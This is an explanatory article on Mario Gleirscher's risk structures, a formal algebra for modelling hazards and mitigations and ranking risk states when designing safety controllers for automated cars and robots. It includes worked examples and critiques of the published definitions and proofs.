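# Mario Gleirscher's risk structures: an algebra for designing safety controllers

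## What risk structures are for and where they came from

A risk structure is a formal model of the dangers a machine may meet while operating and of the actions that can reduce them. The computer scientist Mario Gleirscher developed the idea from 2017 on, first at the Technical University of Munich and then at the University of York. In *RiskStructures* (2021), Gleirscher, Calinescu and Woodcock turned it into an algebra, with a few operations for building large models from small ones and proofs of how these operations behave.

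Gleirscher's work on risk structures is meant for engineers who build machines such as delivery drones, automated cars and robots that work beside people. These machines have to detect when something is going wrong and respond, often without waiting for a person. Someone also has to show that the responses are the right ones, which engineers call assurance. In 2021 Gleirscher and his co-authors judged that automated driving and human-robot collaboration were far from full autonomy in unrestricted environments, and they attributed this largely to difficulties with assurance.

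### A car and its airbag

Suppose a car is following another, and the one in front brakes hard. The gap drops below the safe braking distance. Nobody has been harmed yet, but the short gap can lead to harm, so it is a *hazard*. The event that caused it, the front car's braking, is an *endangerment*. If the cars collide and the driver breaks an arm, that is a *mishap*, an event in which harm, damage or loss occurs. A *mitigation* is an event or action that counters the hazard, such as swerving and braking. *Risk* is the possibility of undesired outcomes when an action could turn out in several ways, and engineers usually judge it by how likely and how severe those outcomes are. The *safety controller* is the part of the car that detects the short gap and triggers the manoeuvre, and it is separate from the part that follows the route.

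An airbag softens a collision but introduces two hazards. It may fail to fire in a crash (a failure on demand), or it may fire when there is no crash (a spurious trip). How bad a spurious trip is depends on who is driving. Gleirscher and colleagues reason that a human driver, shocked and distracted, may lose control and crash, whereas in autonomous mode the shock may injure someone but would be unlikely to cause a crash. The risk from the same fault therefore depends on the situation, which changes while the car moves.

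Two pieces of theory let an engineer write such stories down exactly. A *labelled transition system* is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the event that causes the step. In the example, "front car brakes" labels an arrow from *safe gap* to *short gap*, "swerve and brake" labels an arrow back, and "impact" labels an arrow from *short gap* to *collision*. *Communicating sequential processes*, or CSP, is Tony Hoare's algebra for processes that interact through shared events. The expression a → P describes a process that performs the event a and then behaves as P, and other operators express choice, sequence and running in parallel. A car and its safety controller can be modelled as two processes that must both take part in an event such as "brake" for it to happen. A process's traces are the finite sequences of events it can perform, and Q *refines* P if every trace of Q is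 also a trace of P.

### What hazard analysis already offers

Safety engineers had systematic methods for identifying hazards long before anyone tried to build the results into a robot. In a hazard and operability study, or HazOp, a team goes through the planned operation and lists how each step could deviate from what the designers intended (too late, too strong, not at all), recording the causes, consequences and countermeasures in a table. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list in a table how each component can fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. In fault tree analysis, they start with one undesired event and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Gleirscher (2019), in slides titled *Risk Structures*, classifies HazOp as analysis of processes and scenarios, and the other two as causal reasoning.

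A toy fault tree for the car, with "crash without airbag protection" as the undesired event U, looks like this:

```
U: crash without airbag protection
└─ AND
   ├─ C: collision
   └─ airbag does not fire
      └─ OR
         ├─ S: crash sensor fails
         └─ I: inflator fails
```

A cut set is a set of basic events that together suffice for U, and it is *minimal* if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer suffices. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {C, S} and {C, I}. The set {C, S, I} also suffices, but it is not minimal because either fault alone is enough once the car crashes. The tree can be written as one formula, (C ∧ S) ∨ (C ∧ I) ⇒ U, which shows that no single basic event is enough for U and that both routes to U require a collision.

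The formula doesn't account for the order of events. If the sensor fails a second after the airbag has inflated, C and S have both occurred and U has not. *Dynamic* fault trees record the order, which gives minimal cut sequences instead of minimal cut sets. But both kinds of tree explain how an accident comes about, while a controller on the road has to determine the car's current state, what could happen next and which action leads back to safety, all of which change with the situation.

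Gleirscher (2017) wrote in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* that established techniques rarely provide models that are specialised for the task and can be formally verified. However, Hansen and colleagues had already derived requirements for real-time safety controllers from formal fault trees in 1998, a transition that Gleirscher and his co-authors call elegant.

### From the dissertation to the 2019 preprint

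Gleirscher was dissatisfied with hazard analysis before developing risk structures. *Behavioural Safety of Technical Systems* (Gleirscher, 2014), a doctoral dissertation under Manfred Broy in Munich, named two problems. First, hazard analysis lacked guidance and precision. Engineers who used failure mode analysis and fault trees often relied on subjective assessments, and their models were too poor to capture subtle hazards. Second, hazard analysis neglected the machine's surroundings. The dissertation reports that of some 38,000 accidents with German trucks in 2003, 6 per cent had technical causes, while more than 40 per cent were caused by inadequate speed, inattention or fatigue, most of which an analysis that looks only for broken parts will miss.

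Gleirscher's remedy at the time was a method for checking specifications. The engineer models the behaviour of the machine and its environment together, then searches the specification for defects that could lead to harm. He tried this on a cash machine and a commercial road vehicle. Engineers used the model during development but did not build it into the machine.

Gleirscher and Kugele (2017), in *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning*, wanted an automated vehicle that can always reach the "safest possible state" given the hazards present. They proposed the risk structure as the model a planner uses to find a way to that state. In their version, a hazard can be inactive, active, a contributor to a mishap, or dealt with by one of several mitigations. A risk state fixes one of these phases for every hazard. The risk structure is a *weighted* labelled transition system (Σ, A,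 Δ, W), with risk states Σ, actions A, arrows Δ and weights W. An arrow that activates a hazard is weighted with a probability. An arrow that mitigates one is weighted with a probability and the time, energy or other resources it uses. Every mishap state has a severity, for example marginal, critical or fatal.

From these weights Gleirscher and Kugele computed a risk priority for each state σ:

rp(σ) = Pr(σ → ◊M) · min { sv(μ) : μ ∈ M and μ is reachable from σ }

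M is a chosen set of mishap states, Pr(σ → ◊M) is the probability that the system eventually reaches one of them from σ, and sv(μ) is the severity of the mishap μ. Severities may be grades rather than numbers, so the dot is an operator defined specifically to combine a probability with a grade.

The minimum is an odd choice because it can make a state look less severe than it is. If both a marginal and a fatal mishap are reachable from σ, the formula combines the probability of reaching either of them with the grade *marginal*. Gleirscher and Kugele do call the result a "minimum partial" risk priority. An engineer can avoid the problem by putting only the fatal mishaps into M, but has to think of doing so.

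Gleirscher and Kugele's worked example is a car on autopilot that takes an exit in a tunnel at 30 to 90 km/h. An autopilot sensor can fail, and so can the lane-keeping software of the simpler driver assistance, with illustrative probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. Together, these faults can lead to a fatal high-speed collision. If the sensor fails, the car can fall back on the driver assistance or hand over to the driver. Falling back leaves the collision possible, because the lane-keeping software may fail next. Handing over removes that route and lowers the risk priority to marginal. The next round of analysis adds a third hazard, a driver who is slow to react, and handing over then looks less safe, so the assessment of a state depends on which hazards have been listed.

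The procedure for building the structure alternates between adding the endangerments possible from each known state and adding the mitigations, until neither step adds anything new. It relies on two "oracles", one to decide whether a transition is technically possible and one to estimate its weights. When engineers use the procedure at design time, they have to supply these answers themselves.

In his other paper of that year, Gleirscher left out the weights and worked on reducing the size of the models. A model with ten causal factors, including a sensor fault, an inattentive driver and low fuel, had 7,128 reachable states and 51,984 transitions. Counting only the ways of getting directly into danger left 112 states and 372 transitions. He also introduced constraints between factors to remove combinations that make no sense. For instance, a collision "requires" a near-collision beforehand,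 and careless driving "causes" a near-collision when a human operates the car. These constraints may have to be confirmed with the older techniques, using fault tree analysis for "requires" and failure mode analysis for "causes". In this paper the safety controller is a monitor within the control loop that observes endangerments and triggers mitigations.

A German-language chapter followed in 2018 in *Beiträge zu einer Systemtheorie Sicherheit*, edited by Beyerer and Winzer for acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences. Gleirscher starts from the expectation that a machine's controls should offer options as useful in danger as in normal operation. He also considers how to judge whether a hazard model is plausible and complete.

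Gleirscher moved towards the present theory in a preprint, *Risk Structures: Towards Engineering Risk-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2019). He observed that people identify dangerous situations qualitatively and act to avoid them, and he modelled risk in the same way, leaving the numbers to later refinements. He also divided risk assessment between engineers, who fill in tables of situations and hazards at design time, and the machine, which reassesses some of them as it runs. For example, the chance that a near-collision turns into a collision changes by the second, while the chance that an airbag fails on demand may be stable enough for engineers to establish by experiment.

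### What the 2021 article changed

In the 2021 article the basic unit is the *risk factor*, which stands for one fault, hazard, incident or accident and can be inactive, active or mitigated. The core model has no mishap phase. To represent an accident, an engineer adds another factor, and a later design can then supply a mitigation for it, such as an airbag for a collision. The model also replaces the probabilities on the arrows with a *severity interval* for each factor, which runs from the least to the worst impact expected if the factor becomes active. The article also ranks the phases differently.

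The algebra improves on the 2017 procedure by letting engineers compose risk structures. The earlier procedure built each structure state by state. With the algebra, an engineer writes the structure as an expression, using one operator to join structures in parallel and another to constrain them. Gleirscher and colleagues prove laws for both operators. For example, an engineer can apply constraints in any order without changing the result, and a constraint never adds behaviour. They have in mind cases such as two engineers who each carry out a HazOp of the same machine and then want to combine their models.

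The drawback is that the model no longer includes the probability of reaching a mishap. Gleirscher and his co-authors left it out because engineers will often not know the probabilities with confidence, even if the machine keeps estimating them during operation. They leave probabilistic transitions to future work. An engineer who must show that a particular accident happens less than once in a given number of hours will need more than the 2021 model.

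### The hypothesis and the claim to be first

The article starts from the hypothesis that rigorous design techniques made specifically for risk can make assurance easier than general-purpose formal methods do alone. The support consists of proofs and worked examples from automated driving and a robot arm with a grabber. The article contains no trial in which engineers build the same controller with and without risk structures, so the hypothesis is still more a motivation for the work than a finding.

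Gleirscher and colleagues also believe they are the first to describe risk modelling algebraically in a way that leads to the design of safety controllers. The nearest precedent they found is an algebra for network security that Hamdi and Boudriga published in 2003. Hamdi and Boudriga wrote a general algebraic specification of security risk management, treated each risk analysis as an algebra, and used the specification to check whether the analysis was consistent. They measured the probability and severity of attacks and selected countermeasures by optimising several objectives at once. Their algebra is for assessing risk and doesn't include a method for designing a controller.

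The claim to be first is best read narrowly, because going from a hazard analysis to a safety controller was not new in 2021. Machin and colleagues had already shown how to synthesise a robot safety monitor's intervention rules, starting from a HazOp and using a model checker (a program that searches a model's reachable states) to see whether catastrophic states remained reachable. Gleirscher and his co-authors think risk structures could add an algebraic method and a way to specify dependencies between hazards.

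According to the article's statement of contributions, Gleirscher conceived the work, devised the method and wrote the first draft. Jim Woodcock shared the formal analysis with him, and Woodcock and Radu Calinescu supervised the work and revised the text. The Lloyd's Register Foundation partly funded the work, and Gleirscher held a fellowship from the German Research Foundation (DFG). His DFG project was titled *Prüfbare Erreichung von prüfbar sichersten Zuständen autonomer Maschinen in seltenen Szenarien* (roughly, "verifiably reaching verifiably safest states of autonomous machines in rare scenarios"), which echoes the goal he and Kugele had set in 2017. Its summary of results puts the theory of risk structures first and presents the framework as a generalisation of methods such as dynamic fault tree analysis. It also lists as a shortcoming that YAP, Gleirscher's research tool for writing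 risk models, still depended on manual modelling and on an expert's involvement in the analysis.

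## Turning a hazard analysis into a risk structure

To build a risk structure, an engineer tabulates the hazards, turns each one into a risk factor, combines the factors into a risk space, and adds constraints to remove transitions that seem impossible or irrelevant. Gleirscher and colleagues illustrate this with the car and its airbag. A spurious trip of the airbag can make a human driver lose control, which can lead to a near-collision and then a collision.

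### The table

The table has a row for each situation and a column for each factor, grouped by the action to which the factor belongs. For every cell, the engineer asks how likely the factor is to become active, what accident could follow and how severe it would be, and which other factors are connected with the activation. The engineer then asks what the machine could do in response, what accident risk would remain, and which other factors the response affects. Part of the car's table looks like this, with illustrative values:

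| Situation | Loss of control | Near-collision | Collision | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | near-collision very likely; requires a spurious trip | collision very likely; swerve or brake | medium severity; requires a near-collision | medium severity (shock); causes loss of control |
| Autonomous driving | not applicable | collision very likely; swerve or brake | medium severity; requires a near-collision | medium severity (shock) |
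| Vehicle ahead | as in the current mode | as in the current mode | high severity, medium with airbag | as in the current mode |
| Oncoming vehicle | as in the current mode | as in the current mode | high severity, even with airbag | as in the current mode |

In slides from July 2019, Gleirscher lists accident reports, domain experts and the control software among the sources for such entries. The engineer extends the table by following causal chains backwards and forwards. Working back from a collision, the engineer reaches the near-collision, which the car can mitigate by swerving and braking. That response depends on the brakes, so the engineer adds brake failure as a factor, and then the gradual degradation that precedes it. Working forwards, the engineer can stop at a factor that the machine will not mitigate.

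These tables are not part of the algebra, and the engineer translates them by hand. Dependencies become constraints, responses become mitigation events, and severities become intervals. The 2021 model does not include the likelihoods. For a robot that shares a work cell with a person, *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) recommends one file per activity, such as welding or exchanging a work piece, with factors taken from that activity's hazard list.

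### Risk factors

A risk factor f is a tuple (Ph, Σ, →, ⪯, s). Ph is its set of phases: inactive (0), active (A) and mitigated (M). Σ contains its events, and the arrows → show how they change the phase:

| Phase before | Event | Phase after |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | endangerment, e | active |
| inactive | nominal operation, oₙ | inactive |
| active | direct mitigation, m_d | inactive |
| active | mitigation, m | mitigated |
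| active | endangered operation, oₑ | active |
| mitigated | recovery, m_r | inactive |
| mitigated | renewed endangerment, ē | active |
| mitigated | mitigated operation, oₘ | mitigated |

Each of these labels stands for a set of concrete events in the machine and its surroundings. For example, for a near-collision, m_d contains the successful swerve-and-brake manoeuvres. In every phase, the sets on the outgoing arrows must together cover everything that can happen, so that the factor can follow the machine without blocking it.

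The phase order ⪯ ranks the active phase below the other two. It does not rank inactive against mitigated, although an engineer may add that ranking. In the car example, each severity interval s runs from the least to the worst expected impact, in made-up "negativity units". The intervals are [10, 20) for the collision, [5, 18) for the near-collision, [5, 12) for the spurious trip and [2, 17) for the loss of control.

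Factors differ in how the machine can get out of the active phase:

- A *final* factor has no mitigation at all (m and m_d are both empty), like a collision in a car without an airbag.
- A *directly reducible* factor can return straight to inactive. Driving too close to the car in front is an example, because braking restores the gap.
- An *indirectly reducible* factor has to pass through the mitigated phase. A car with failed brakes can reach a repair shop and halt there, but the factor becomes inactive only after the repair.

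Gleirscher and colleagues also call a factor *strongly reducible* if fewer events can activate it from the mitigated phase than from the inactive phase. They want degraded brakes to be strongly reducible, where the mitigation is to drive to the roadside and halt.

The event sets can also represent uncertainty. For example, the engineer can put a low-confidence sensor report of an obstacle within the safe braking distance into both e and oₙ. After this event, the model allows the near-collision factor to be either active or still inactive until further measurements determine which. Similarly, an overlap between m and oₑ represents uncertainty about whether a mitigation has worked. A factor is *deterministic* if it has no such overlaps in any phase. The overlaps show that there is uncertainty, but not how much.

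### The risk space

The risk space is the set of all risk states, that is, of all ways to assign one phase to every factor. For the spurious trip and the loss of control, in that order, it has nine states:

```
(0,0)   (0,A)   (0,M)
(A,0)   (A,A)   (A,M)
(M,0)   (M,A)   (M,M)
```

In (A,0), for example, the airbag has fired by mistake and the driver still has control. With n factors of three phases each, the space has 3ⁿ states. Most of them will not matter for a given machine, so constraints narrow the model down.

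### Constraints

A constraint is a set of permitted pairs (σ, σ′), where σ is the risk state before a step and σ′ the state after it. Nine states give 81 such pairs, including those in which nothing changes. Gleirscher and colleagues define the two basic constraints as follows:

**f causes g** permits (σ, σ′) if: σ(f) ≠ A and σ′(f) = A and σ(g) ≠ M ⇒ σ′(g) = A

**f requires g** permits (σ, σ′) if: σ′(f) = A ⇒ σ(g) = A

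In words, if f becomes active and g is not in its mitigated phase, "causes" demands that g be active after the same step. "Requires" permits f to be active after a step only if g was active before it. The car model contains both "spurious trip causes loss of control" and "loss of control requires spurious trip". Three steps show how they differ:

| Step | Spurious trip causes loss of control | Loss of control requires spurious trip |
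|---|---|---|
| (0,0) → (A,0): the airbag fires, the driver keeps control | forbidden | permitted |
| (0,0) → (A,A): the airbag fires and the driver loses control in the same step | permitted | forbidden |
| (A,0) → (A,A): the driver loses control one step after the airbag fires | permitted | permitted |

Together, the formulas forbid the first two steps, and the third can't happen unless the first already has. In a model programmed from the formulas as printed, the airbag could never fire by mistake and the driver could never lose control if nothing was active at the start. Gleirscher and his co-authors clearly don't intend this. The graph they generated with YAP for this pair of constraints contains the joint step from (0,0) to (A,A), so the tool evidently applies "requires" less strictly than the formula does.

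The formula for "requires" is also stricter than its description in words. According to the article's overview of constraints, the *activation* of one factor f requires the prior activation of another. But the formula applies even if f was already active before the step, so it also restricts steps in which f stays active. Suppose the airbag deflates, which ends the spurious trip, while the driver is still struggling for control. If the car then gets too close to another one, the formula forbids that step, because the loss of control is active after it and the spurious trip was not active before it. The model therefore excludes a near-collision in a situation where one is likely. Of the 81 pairs in the two-factor example, "requires" forbids 18, and in six of these the driver had already lost control. Adding the condition σ(f) ≠ A would make the formula match its description.

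"Causes" forbids only eight pairs. It makes an exception if g is mitigated, on the assumption that a mitigation also protects against g being triggered again. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest a stricter "alwaysCauses" for cases where that assumption is false. In the 2019 preprint, Gleirscher made no such exception and required g to be active as long as f was, which would have made it impossible to mitigate g separately.

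Other constraints include "prevents", which stops one factor from activating another, and "preventsMit", which stops its mitigation. A variant of "requires" asks for at least one of several factors, like an OR gate in a fault tree. Gleirscher uses it for the robot's work cell, where the robot arm can touch the operator only if at least one of three factors is already active: a person's arm and the robot are on the shared workbench at the same time, a person is in the safeguarded area, or a person is close to the welding spot.

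"Excludes" deactivates other factors so that the analyst can concentrate on the most pressing one. In a June 2019 model of a car, Gleirscher arranged five factors in a chain: an occupied course, increased collision risk, a collision course, an inevitable collision and the collision itself. Each factor after the first requires the one before it and excludes all the earlier ones. A sixth factor, a fault in the perception system, excludes the four that precede the collision. Obstacles remain when a car's sensors fail, so a factor in this model may be inactive only because the car has stopped tracking the danger.

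### The car model and its size

With all four factors inactive at the start, the car's risk structure is:

[((spurious trip ‖ loss of control) ‖ near-collision) ‖ collision]_C

The operator ‖ joins structures in parallel, and [·]_C applies the constraints in C. Besides the two constraints above, C contains "collision requires near-collision" and "loss of control preventsMit near-collision". The second means that a driver who has lost control can't mitigate a near-collision by swerving and braking. Loss of control also prevents its own mitigation, so in this model the driver never regains control.

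Four factors with three phases each allow 81 states. Gleirscher and colleagues count five relevant states in the constrained model, and the swerve-and-brake manoeuvre covers only one of them. An engineer can thus see from the graph in which states the car has no response.

They also built a larger car model with six factors, including brake failure and brake degradation. YAP gives each factor a fourth phase for mishaps, which makes 4⁶ = 4,096 possible states. Constraints narrowed these to 24, and YAP generated the model in 66 milliseconds. The reduction is useful because a person can inspect 24 states. But it doesn't show whether the other 4,072 are harmless or impossible, which depends entirely on the constraints. A single timing also doesn't show how the tool would perform with 30 factors.

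### Merging two analyses

Suppose one team studies the airbag and lists the spurious trip and the loss of control, while another studies driving and lists the loss of control, the near-collision and the collision. Their risk spaces have 9 and 27 states, which gives 243 pairs. Parallel composition keeps only the pairs in which the shared factor, loss of control, is in the same phase on both sides, since a driver can't both have and lack control. This leaves 81 states, as many as if one team had listed all four factors. Gleirscher and colleagues prove that composing separate analyses always gives the same risk space as listing all the factors together. In the merged model, either structure can take a step alone or both can step together, provided each shared factor is still in the same phase on both sides afterwards.

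Their laws for composition come with conditions:

- *Idempotence*, R ‖ R = R, holds for deterministic structures. Merging an analysis with a copy of itself then changes nothing. Gleirscher had stated this for every structure in 2019. The restriction matters because, if event sets overlap, the same event could take one copy into the active phase and leave the other inactive.
- *Commutativity*, R₁ ‖ R₂ = R₂ ‖ R₁, holds for all structures.
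- *Associativity*, (R₁ ‖ R₂) ‖ R₃ = R₁ ‖ (R₂ ‖ R₃), has a proof for structures with no factors in common and another for structures with exactly the same factors.

Analyses of one machine will usually overlap in part, as the two teams' lists do, and neither proof of associativity covers partial overlap. The first lemma's text refers to disjoint sets, and its proof sketch relies on there being no shared factors, although its formula only rules out factors that occur in all three structures, which would allow overlaps between pairs. Two teams can merge their models without associativity. If a third analysis arrives, say from the brake supplier, the engineers can't assume that the order of merging is irrelevant and should compare the results of different orders.

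Gleirscher and colleagues also leave open when constraining models before merging them gives the same result as constraining the merged model. If each team has already constrained its own model, the merged model may therefore differ from the one the teams would have built together.

### Why constraints only remove behaviour

A step survives a set of constraints if every one of them permits it. Applying constraints thus means intersecting sets of permitted pairs, and the result of an intersection doesn't depend on the order:

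[[R]_C₁]_C₂ = [R]_C₁∪C₂

Applying the same constraint a second time has no further effect. Adding a constraint cannot create new behaviour, because each step of the constrained structure [R]_C must also be a step of the original structure R. Gleirscher and colleagues follow a trace event by event to show that [R]_C refines R.

Engineers usually welcome refinement because a design that does less has fewer ways to go wrong. But a risk structure describes the machine's surroundings as well as the machine. The same constraint can express a requirement that the machine must meet or an assumption about its surroundings, and the algebra treats both alike. If the assumption is false, the constraint removes a danger from the model that still exists in reality.

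The car example contains such an assumption. Gleirscher and his co-authors describe the spurious trip as one of possibly several causes of a loss of control, but the constraint "loss of control requires spurious trip" makes it the only one. The model therefore can't represent a driver losing control by skidding on ice. When the constraints forbid a step, the structure accepts the event but stays in its old state, so a safety controller that relied on the model would act as if the driver still had control.

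A missing factor is harder to notice because it appears in no constraint or state. If nobody lists ice on the road, all the laws still hold for the remaining factors. Gleirscher accepts this limit and writes that the model cannot be used to reason about "absolute safety". In the July 2019 slides, Gleirscher says a risk structure covers a "partial hazard profile" and presents the complete profile only as a vision.

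### Four kinds of mismatch

Constraints and factors describe the same machine separately, which makes it possible to compare them with each other and with the process (the machine operating in its surroundings). Gleirscher and colleagues name four kinds of transition on which they disagree:

| Transition | Constraints | Factors | Process | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | permit it | do not provide it | either | remove it |
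| Irrelevant | forbid it | provide it | either | remove it |
| Imperceptible | forbid it | do not provide it | can perform it | could mark it for later study |
| Unrealised | permit it | provide it | cannot perform it | could remove it |

The constraint operator removes only sensible and irrelevant transitions. Sensible transitions don't arise in the basic model, because its factors accept every event. Handling the other two kinds requires knowledge of the process, and Gleirscher and his co-authors suggest dealing with them as the model grows.

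The process can perform the skid on ice and the factors provide it, but the constraints forbid it. By these definitions the skid is irrelevant, and the operator removes it. The 2019 preprint had a more careful definition, in which a transition was imperceptible if the process could perform it and the factors *or* the constraints left it out, so the skid would also have been a candidate for study. In the 2021 article, such a transition is imperceptible only if *both* leave it out.

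An engineer can still look for false constraints by comparing the model with the machine in operation. In the June 2019 slides, Gleirscher suggests that an unexpected order of events may mean that the machine can't observe something, its monitor is incomplete, or the model doesn't fit the context. He also lists what to check on each path to a mishap: whether the state before the mishap is a cause of it, whether the machine can detect the earlier state in which it should act, and whether the mitigation reduces the danger. The engineer can't answer these questions from the algebra and needs tests, data or a separate model of the process.

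### When a mitigation creates a risk

A robot arm picks up work pieces with a grabber. Water or oil can make the grabber slippery, and the arm may then drop the object and damage it. The robot can increase the pressure, but too much pressure may also damage the object. Gleirscher and colleagues model this with five factors: wet surface, slippery grabber, high pressure, failure to hold, and object damage. Object damage is final and requires either high pressure or a failure to hold.

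The model does not record that the response to slipping leads to high pressure. The article lists a constraint for cases where mitigating one factor activates another, but YAP did not yet support it. High pressure can still become active because no constraint forbids it, but readers of the graph have to work out the reason themselves.

Gleirscher and his co-authors left out the constraint "high pressure causes object damage" because they planned for the robot to limit the pressure in time. Under the formula for "causes", damage would begin in the same step as high pressure, so the robot would have no chance to act. Without the constraint, damage may or may not follow, which allows for the intervention without assuming that it succeeds.

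The two mitigations also conflict. Another constraint prevents the robot from mitigating slipping by squeezing harder once it has mitigated high pressure by limiting it. If a wet object needs a firmer grip than it can withstand, the engineer has to add another response to the model, such as putting the object down.

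## Deciding which risk state is safer

When a machine can respond to a danger in several ways, its safety controller needs a rule for comparing the resulting risk states. Gleirscher and colleagues define three such rules, which they call *mitigation orders*. Each determines when a state σ′ is at least as good as a state σ. The researchers write the better state on the right because mitigation moves from worse states to better ones.

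### Two orders without numbers

The *full order* requires every factor to be in at least as good a phase in σ′ as in σ:

σ ⪯ₘ σ′ ⇔ for every factor f, σ(f) ⪯ σ′(f)

The basic phase order does not rank "inactive" against "mitigated". If even one factor is inactive in one state and mitigated in another, the full order can't compare the two states, however much the other factors have improved.

The *relaxed order*, σ ≲ₘ σ′, requires σ(f) ⪯ σ′(f) only for factors whose phases in σ and σ′ are ranked by the phase order. With basic three-phase factors, this means that σ′ is at least as good as σ if every factor active in σ′ is also active in σ.

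In 2017, Gleirscher and Kugele ranked "mitigated" below "inactive", so a car halted at a repair shop with failed brakes was in a worse state than a car with working brakes. Under the relaxed order of 2021, each of these states is at least as good as the other. Gleirscher and colleagues call the relaxed order a partial order, but it is a *preorder*, because a partial order does not allow two different states to each be at least as good as the other.

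An engineer can restore the 2017 ranking by adding it to every factor, which makes the full and relaxed orders coincide. But adding phases without ranking them all can cause problems. Suppose a factor has a weak and a strong mitigated phase, and the engineer ranks neither against "inactive". The relaxed order then allows changes from strong to inactive and from inactive to weak, but not from strong to weak. A controller that checked each step separately could therefore end up in a worse state than it started in.

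### The strong order

The *strong order* uses the severity intervals of the factors. The severity S(σ) of a state is the *convex hull* of the intervals of its active factors, which is the smallest interval that covers them all. Inactive and mitigated factors contribute nothing. The strong order σ ≤ₘ σ′ holds if at least one of these conditions does:

- neither bound of S(σ′) is higher than the corresponding bound of S(σ)
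- S(σ′) lies within S(σ) and is narrower

Gleirscher and colleagues justify the second condition by the reduced uncertainty about the consequences. The car's spurious trip, with interval [5, 12), and its loss of control, with [2, 17), show how the three orders differ. The pairs below give the phases of these two factors, in that order:

| States compared | Full order | Relaxed order | Strong order |
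|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) and (A,0) | (A,0) is better | (A,0) is better | (A,0) is better |
| (A,M) and (0,0) | no ranking | (0,0) is better | (0,0) is better |
| (M,0) and (0,0) | no ranking | equally good | equally good |
| (0,A) and (A,0) | no ranking | no ranking | (A,0) is better |

In the last row, each state has an active factor that the other lacks, so only the severities can decide between them.

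Theorem 1 of the article states that each order extends the one before it:

σ ⪯ₘ σ′ ⇒ σ ≲ₘ σ′ ⇒ σ ≤ₘ σ′

The first implication follows directly because the relaxed order only adds a second way for each factor to satisfy it. For the second, suppose σ ≲ₘ σ′. Then every factor active in σ′ is also active in σ, so S(σ′) covers some or all of the intervals that S(σ) covers. Dropping intervals can leave the hull unchanged, raise its lower bound, lower its upper bound, or do both, and each result meets one of the two conditions.

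The theorem would fail without the second condition. Suppose a car has a near-collision, [5, 18), and a loss of control, [2, 17). The hull of the two intervals is [2, 18). When the driver regains control, the hull becomes [5, 18). The lower bound has risen, so the first condition fails even though one of the dangers is gone.

The proof also assumes that "active" is the riskiest phase of every factor. YAP's mishap phase is worse, but the hull as defined leaves out factors in that phase, so a mishap would appear to reduce severity. To use the theorem with four-phase factors, an engineer has to count factors in the mishap phase as well.

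### Ranking the states of the car

The hulls for the car's five relevant states are:

| Active factors | Intervals | Hull |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | empty |
| spurious trip, loss of control | [5, 12), [2, 17) | [2, 17) |
| spurious trip, loss of control, near-collision | [5, 12), [2, 17), [5, 18) | [2, 18) |
| near-collision | [5, 18) | [5, 18) |
| collision | [10, 20) | [10, 20) |

From these, Gleirscher and colleagues obtain the following ranking, from worst to best:

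1. collision
2. near-collision alone, tied with near-collision plus spurious trip plus loss of control
3. spurious trip plus loss of control
4. no active factor

The tie is awkward because a driver can swerve and brake only while still in control. Under the relaxed order, the near-collision alone is strictly better. Theorem 1 allows the tie because it preserves "at least as good" but not "strictly better".

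The cause lies in the definition of the strong order. Let S(σ) = [a, b) and S(σ′) = [c, d). Both conditions require d ≤ b. If d ≤ b and c ≤ a, the first condition holds. If d ≤ b and c > a, the second holds. The lower bounds therefore cancel out:

σ ≤ₘ σ′ ⇔ d ≤ b

The strong order compares only the worst cases. It ranks a state with hull [16, 17) as safer than one with hull [1, 18), although the first is sure to be bad and the second may be nearly harmless. That may be a sensible rule where caution is needed, but an engineer's estimates of the lower bounds don't affect the ranking.

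### Is the order linear?

Lemma 5 of the article states that the strong order is *linear* over classes of states with equal hulls. In a linear order, any two items are comparable, and two different items can't each be at least as good as the other. The strong order meets the first condition, since either d ≤ b or b ≤ d, but it fails the second in the car example, where the different hulls [5, 18) and [2, 18) tie.

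Gleirscher and colleagues miss this in their proof because they call two classes equal if each is at least as good as the other, which makes the second part true by definition. But they formed the classes by a stricter test, equality of the intervals. Gleirscher used the same argument in the 2019 preprint.

The difference affects the later result that there is always a single riskiest class. In the car's full risk space, every state with an active collision has the upper bound 20, but its hull is [10, 20), [5, 20) or [2, 20) depending on what else is active, so three classes tie for riskiest. The result would hold if states were grouped by upper bound, with a separate class for states where nothing is active.

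Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from the tie in the car example that the order needs refining. They point out that someone might prefer the state with the smaller lower bound, but that the near-collision alone has two fewer active factors. They add that YAP already distinguishes states whose hulls differ only in the lower bound, but they don't explain which state it ranks as safer. To be consistent with Theorem 1, it would have to be the one with the *higher* lower bound, since removing a danger can raise that bound but never lower it. Some ties would still remain. For example, a near-collision has the hull [5, 18) with or without a spurious trip, so no rule based only on hulls can separate those two states.

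### Where the upper bounds come from

Which state counts as safer depends only on the upper bounds, so it matters how the engineer chooses them. A near-collision has an upper bound of 18, even though it can lead to a collision, whose worst expected impact is 20. With an upper bound of 20, a near-collision would count as just as bad as a collision. Gleirscher and colleagues explain the lower figure by saying that the swerve-and-brake manoeuvre makes the consequences of a collision less likely. The severity interval therefore includes a judgement about likelihood, although the model has no probabilities.

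The spurious trip's upper bound of 12 accounts for the possibility that the driver regains control after the airbag deflates. The model's constraints rule out that recovery, so the interval and the transitions are based on different assumptions.

Gleirscher and colleagues suggest checking the intervals against the constraints. If f causes g, f's interval should lie within g's, and if f requires g, f's interval should contain g's. Gleirscher had proposed the reverse in 2019. The spurious trip and the loss of control pass both checks. In a model of these two factors with only the "causes" constraint, seven of the twelve mitigations strictly reduce risk, compared with five if the engineer swaps the intervals. But the car model as a whole doesn't pass, because a collision requires a near-collision and the collision's interval, [10, 20), does not contain the near-collision's, [5, 18). This doesn't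 affect the ranking, because only the lower bound violates the constraint.

### One consequence on one scale

Suppose a robot may damage two separate objects, and each loss has the interval [5, 12). If both losses occur, the hull of the intervals is still [5, 12), while their sum is [10, 24). A controller that used the strong order would not distinguish damaging one object from damaging both. Nor would it distinguish injuring one person from injuring several, if the engineer gave each person a factor with the same interval.

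Gleirscher and colleagues therefore restrict the strong order to models in which all severities measure a single compound consequence on one scale. The car model meets this condition because every interval describes the impact on the driver. They acknowledge that it is hard to put an injured operator and a damaged object on the same scale, and leave the choice of scale to the engineer.

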